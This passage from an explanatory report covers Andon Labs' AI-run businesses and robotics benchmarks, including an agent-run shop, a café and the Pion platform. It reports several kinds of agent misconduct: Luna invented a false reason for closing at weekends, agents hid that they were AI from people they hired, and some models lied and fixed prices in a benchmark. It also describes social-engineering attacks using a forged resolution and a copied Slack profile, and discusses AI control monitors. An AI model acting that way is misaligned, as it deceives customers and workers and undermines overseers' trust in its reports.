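Wilkins calls this a catastrophe, while Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, called it "enormous progress". They were judging different things. Dozens of reporters were trying to break the shop, so the trial is a poor guide to how it would trade in an ordinary office, where Claudius was mostly avoiding losses by December. It is a better guide to the risk of fraud, because forging a board resolution takes little effort and a thief would have more reason than a reporter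 to try it.

### Robots and floor plans

People carried the boxes in all of these experiments. Backlund says an agent that acts in the physical world must either hire people or control robots. In the autumn of 2025, Andon Labs published two benchmarks for the skills an agent needs to control robots.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by putting them in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray. Some robotics companies let a language model decide what to do and leave the exact movements to a second model. This robot was simple enough not to need the second model, so the benchmark tested only the decisions. The six tasks were based on delivering butter in an office. The robot had to find packages, work out which held butter, notice that a person had left their desk, wait until someone had taken the butter, plan a long route in short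 stages, and finally do the whole delivery.

Each model tried each task five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 40 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37 percent and GPT-5 with 30 percent. Three people who steered the same robot through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks in advance, averaged 95 percent. No model passed the test of noticing that someone was missing. Grok 4 announced a delivery and drove off six seconds later, before anyone could pick up the butter.

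The gap between people and models is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the models is uncertain. In 30 attempts each, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 12 and Opus 4.1 passed 11. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that special training for robotics did not help, because a Gemini model with that training passed 8 (27 percent). But the difference between 8 and 12 passes could easily arise by chance.

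During development, the charging dock failed while the robot's battery was running down. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repeatedly tried to dock, and filled pages with mock therapy notes and a musical about its situation. When the researchers recreated the problem with Claude Sonnet 4, it only used more capital letters and emojis. Petersson therefore finds the episode less worrying than the lying in Vending-Bench.

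The other benchmark, *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model can understand a space from pictures. It gave models about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and asked for floor plans. A program compared each plan with the real one, mainly on which rooms connect and how they rank by size. Most models' plans were no better than plans drawn without photographs. Petersson later said on the podcast that no model beat chance, but his paper names four that did: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. All four scored well below the human score.

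A second version tests only agents, which can keep notes from one apartment to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, random plans score 0 on its scale and a perfect plan scores 1. People score about 0.59 on a subset of the apartments. The first paper suggests why they lose points. Its human plans always connected the rooms correctly but sometimes ranked their sizes wrongly, which also lowers the score for connections.

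### The Safe Autonomous Organization

Vectorview had offered to audit other companies' models, but by August 2025 Andon Labs said its mission was to build and run autonomous organisations itself, to expose their safety problems before they could do widespread harm. The company bases its case for a Safe Autonomous Organization on one claim in its Y Combinator directory entry, that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage."

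A human in the loop is a person who must approve what an AI system does. If such people cannot keep an organisation safe, its safety has to come from how it is built. The entry proposes drawing on AI control, a field that studies safeguards meant to work even when a model is trying to get around them. The company would test these safeguards in its own businesses and expand step by step. The entry gives no argument for its premise that human approval fails.

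The August report offers some support for this. Because there were only seven machines, staff could follow nearly every conversation with a customer, but they could not follow the agents' reasoning, tool use or messages to each other. Andon Labs therefore had other models read the records. Some checked short stretches in real time, and another reviewed longer stretches afterwards. The company also gave its agents a place to write notes and read what they wrote there, although it had told them that nobody else could see it.

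The same report shows people doing well at approving the few actions that matter, which is a different job from reading everything. A reviewer stopped an agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms for an imaginary client. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person had to make the final purchase. Andon Labs wrote that it would keep people in that role for high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand such attacks. In August 2025, the company was therefore relying on human oversight, a protection it dismisses in its directory entry.

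The claim makes more sense as a prediction. A person can think about each order when approving a handful a day, but will probably start clicking through when there are thousands. The Journal's PlayStation may be an early example. It cost far more than $80, so someone presumably approved it, though perhaps only to see what would happen. Andon Labs has not published figures on how often human reviewers let bad decisions through or how often its monitoring models catch them, and nobody can say which protection is better without both.

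The evidence from 2025 on letting one AI agent supervise another is discouraging. Seymour Cash, the supervising agent, usually gave way to Claudius and gave up its authority after being presented with a forged document. Andon Labs' monitoring models often couldn't tell whether an agent's statement was true, because they saw too little of the record. These problems arose in a very simple business. Petersson still considered such businesses among the best suited to AI when he spoke at an event covered by Fortune (2026), where he said that agents perform better in simpler operations.

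## A shop, a café and a product for running companies, 2026

### Bengt, the office agent

Andon Labs could not change its vending machines quickly because they were in other companies' offices. Petersson told Latent Space that the laboratories' bureaucracy prevented even simple changes, such as adding a camera. The company therefore set up an agent called Bengt in its own office. Bengt grew out of the vending machine agent but had many more tools: email and spending without limits, a terminal for writing code, internet access, a phone number and a camera. Petersson says the company monitored it closely.

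The founders once told Bengt to make either $100 or $1,000 (on the podcast they could not remember which). It immediately signed up as both a worker and a customer on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and looked for price gaps to exploit. It also started a design studio and tried to sell simple graphics for $100 each. Petersson thinks such businesses provide no value, and he is more interested in when an agent will be able to start one that does.

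Bengt needed people for physical work. It hired a man online to assemble a gym, phoned him with instructions, watched him through the camera and paid him, without telling him it was an AI. When the founders asked it to train a face-recognition model on the staff, it offered to buy Backlund something from Amazon if he stood still for a good picture. According to Petersson, essentially the same agent went on to run the shop and the café.

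### Luna's shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop at 2102 Union Street in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000 to run the shop, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Luna, which runs on Claude, could do what it liked with the space but had to aim for a profit, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026, according to the online publication Pirate Wires.

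Luna chose to open a gift shop. Andon Market's website offers art prints, books, games, candles, stationery, artisan food and a free cup of coffee. It includes the line "We believe in the analog" and gives Luna's title as "Owner", though Andon Labs holds the lease. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the shelves held the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop as looking like any other boutique with "mediocre home decor".

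According to Andon Labs' launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them". Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Fortune reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while a part-timer told Pirate Wires he was one of three. The staff greet customers and restock shelves. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Petersson describes the shop as a business with no human "decision-makers", though it still needs people for physical work.

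Even that description is hard to check. After sceptics on the forum Hacker News asked for logs separating human decisions from Luna's, the agent replied in Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*. Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders, schedules and publicity, most of them without human input. It said it turned to "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs, when a tool broke, or when it lacked an ability or was unsure of its strategy. An agent's own account of its independence is weak evidence, much weaker than logs would be, especially as Andon Labs' earlier agents had invented colleagues and tools.

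The first problems appeared within two weeks. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported muddled staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported in September, more than five months after the opening, that the shop was still losing money, though its employees were content.

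The scheduling trouble also closed the shop at weekends. When someone asked whether the shop was open, Luna replied that it had decided to close at weekends during the early phase, to give the team a break and let it focus on operations. In fact, Luna had scheduled people to work. Backlund explained on the podcast that Luna had lost track of its scheduling tools and begun keeping the rota in its own text files, which became a mess. After talking to employees, it stopped opening the shop at weekends and then came up with a plausible reason. The website later listed opening hours for all seven days.

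The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, makes the more serious allegations that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, watched its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. An AI system wrote this summary, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warns readers not to treat the register's contents as its official view. One of the founders acknowledged on the podcast that headlines had reported that Luna failed to tell people it was an AI. Backlund said the two people Luna hired were "fully aware".

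### The late employee

By August, one employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy that covered this, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy and needed a reminder before acting. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings before recommending dismissal. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

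The headlines about an AI firing a human therefore overstate Luna's part. Luna made a recommendation only after a person had brought up the rule. Andon Labs required human approval for the decision that could hurt someone most, much as it had for large purchases in 2025.

The evidence from Andon Market suggests that Luna was a neglectful boss. Luna let someone be late for three-quarters of their shifts before acting, which few managers would do. The part-timer who spoke to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job he had ever had and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". The case attracted attention because people fear the opposite, a harsh machine boss. In KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), a radio report from the shop, some advocates warn of an age of "robo-bosses".

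This is only mildly reassuring. The workers' pay and legal protection come from Andon Labs, and other companies that put an agent in charge may offer less. Luna may also become stricter, since its laxness seems to result from poor memory and a tendency to wait for prompts, both of which developers are trying to fix.

### Mona's café

The company had wanted to open a café in San Francisco, but Petersson says getting permission to sell food there would have taken about four months. In Stockholm it took two weeks. Stockholm was also a better test, because Petersson expected models to know American bureaucracy well from training on so much English text about the United States. Their Swedish was fine, but he wanted to know whether they also understood the details of Swedish permits.

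The Swedish café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. It began by turning the lease into a list of tasks in order of urgency, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. These included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Within days it was advertising jobs. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) adds that Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating.

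Managing stock was much harder because food, unlike candles, spoils, so a café has to order the right amount at the right time. Before the opening, Mona bought a large quantity of tomatoes about two weeks too early, and they rotted. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, it then ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches to avoid more spoilage. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers.

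Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the model's limited memory, saying that Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of its context window.

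Her explanation fits duplicate orders but not the eggs or the tinned tomatoes. Avoiding those mistakes required matching purchases to the menu and to what the kitchen could cook, not remembering earlier orders. A barista does this easily because they can see the kitchen, whereas Mona's information about it came mostly from messages. This may also be why the paperwork went so well, since nearly everything needed for a permit application is in writing.

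Landymore, citing the Associated Press, writes that by 12 May, about four weeks after opening, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped that the spending was mostly on one-off costs. That was plausible at the time, because the deposit alone would account for most of the spending if it came out of the same budget.

In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. It had taken in about $200 a day in its first weeks, which ten sales would match only if they averaged $20 each. Many of the early visitors probably came out of curiosity. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, before rent, wages and ingredients. The café needs more customers or a much cheaper agent, because better ordering could not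 close that gap.

### Publicity and evidence

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, on the San Francisco news site SFist, Barmann (2026) writes that the shop has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool". He concedes that his own article gives the company more publicity.

The founders reply that they want to see how models behave in situations that will soon be common, as Backlund said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Petersson expects many people to work for AI agents one day and fears that by default this will go badly for them. Andon Labs is therefore collecting examples of what makes an AI a bad employer, so that developers can build better AI employers before such jobs are widespread.

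The founders say publicity is also part of the plan. Petersson told Latent Space that the company's mission includes showing the public and policymakers that models are far more than chatbots. He said that someone who thinks of them only as chatbots will find the idea of pausing AI development ridiculous. When asked which business might come next, he said it would be whatever tells the story best. Backlund advised people who want to sell tests to laboratories to publish something that gets attention and then approach the laboratories. Barmann is therefore right that the shop works as marketing, but it can also produce useful findings.

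It is less clear how much outsiders can learn from the two sites. One of the founders, probably Petersson, acknowledged on the podcast that a shop and a café cannot show with statistical confidence which models make a profit in the real world, but he thought they could still show whether an agent behaves in ways people should trust. This is reasonable for behaviour that would be alarming even once, such as inventing a reason for closing the shop. But the public record is mostly anecdotes, with no count of how often Luna or Mona handled the same kind of task correctly.

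The comparison between the sites is also weak. They differ in model, city, type of business and budget, so nobody can tell whether Mona's troubles come from Gemini or from selling food. The comparison includes no similar shop with a human manager. Many new boutiques and cafés lose money in their first year, and Andon Labs points to high rents and wages. The founders said they plan to let different models run the same shop, which would remove some of these problems, though sales would still change with the season and as the novelty wears off.

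How the company pays for two loss-making sites is only partly public. Axios described the shop as "Anthropic-backed", but other reports present the lease and the budget as Andon Labs' own, so the phrase may mean only that Luna runs on Claude. The podcast's host said the company was by then working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Petersson said the company was hiring and had too much to do.

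### Pion

In September 2026, Andon Labs offered the software behind its own businesses to outsiders under the name Pion. A user can hand an existing business or a new idea to an agent that runs continuously and has email, a phone, a bank account, a browser and a secure computer. Pion is a research preview, and users have to join a waiting list.

The company explained why it built Pion in a post called "Why we built Pion", which technews (2026) summarises in Japanese in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*. For about two years, Andon Labs had been asking when AI systems would be able to acquire resources in the real world on their own. Its shop and café were still losing money, but the company saw them improve with each better model and expected both to become profitable. Andon Labs could not run enough businesses itself to learn where agents succeed and fail in other trades. Pion lets other people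 supply the businesses, which is also an answer to the objection that two sites prove little.

Andon Labs argues in the post that autonomous businesses could make goods and services cheaper if people supervise them and the models share human aims. A model with other aims could spend its earnings on those. The company also admits that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and says strong automatic monitoring therefore has to come first.

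That condition is hard to meet, because the company's monitoring models had already struggled with seven vending machines. Pion could add many more businesses, in trades that Andon Labs knows less well. Andon Labs can use the waiting list to limit their number until its monitoring improves, but it also has a commercial reason to let people in.

The summary calls it dangerously optimistic to expect smarter models to fix the failures. Some of the most capable models lied and fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena, which supports that worry. An agent on Pion deals with real suppliers and customers, so the same conduct there would be fraud or an illegal cartel.

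### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The first detailed results from Pion come from Andon Labs' own use of it. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, three models each launched five businesses they had devised themselves. Each business had $1,000, a bank account with a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agent running it could create other agents to help, but humans could not help.

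The rules banned cold outreach, which means contacting strangers to sell them something. This prevents agents from sending masses of "slop" emails, which Backlund had worried about on the podcast. The businesses also had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. That last rule partly meets Petersson's wish for businesses that provide value.

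All fifteen lost money. The sales and losses listed for each business on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page add up as follows:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 | $311 |

The benchmark ranks models by average profit. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have broken even and ranked above it. Claude Fable 5.2 came second but made 11 of the 12 sales, including four for a business called Santa Picked Up and two for one that made funeral programmes at short notice. Claude did best at getting strangers to pay for something, though 11 sales across five businesses is a small number.

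A new company has to spend money before it earns any, and 77 hours is very little time to earn it back. A run of several months would be a fairer test of profit and would make doing nothing a less attractive strategy. The short run does show how much easier the Vending-Bench 2 simulation is, where customers come to the machine every day without advertising. GPT-6 Astra leads that benchmark, but on Pion the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had to find its own customers and found none.
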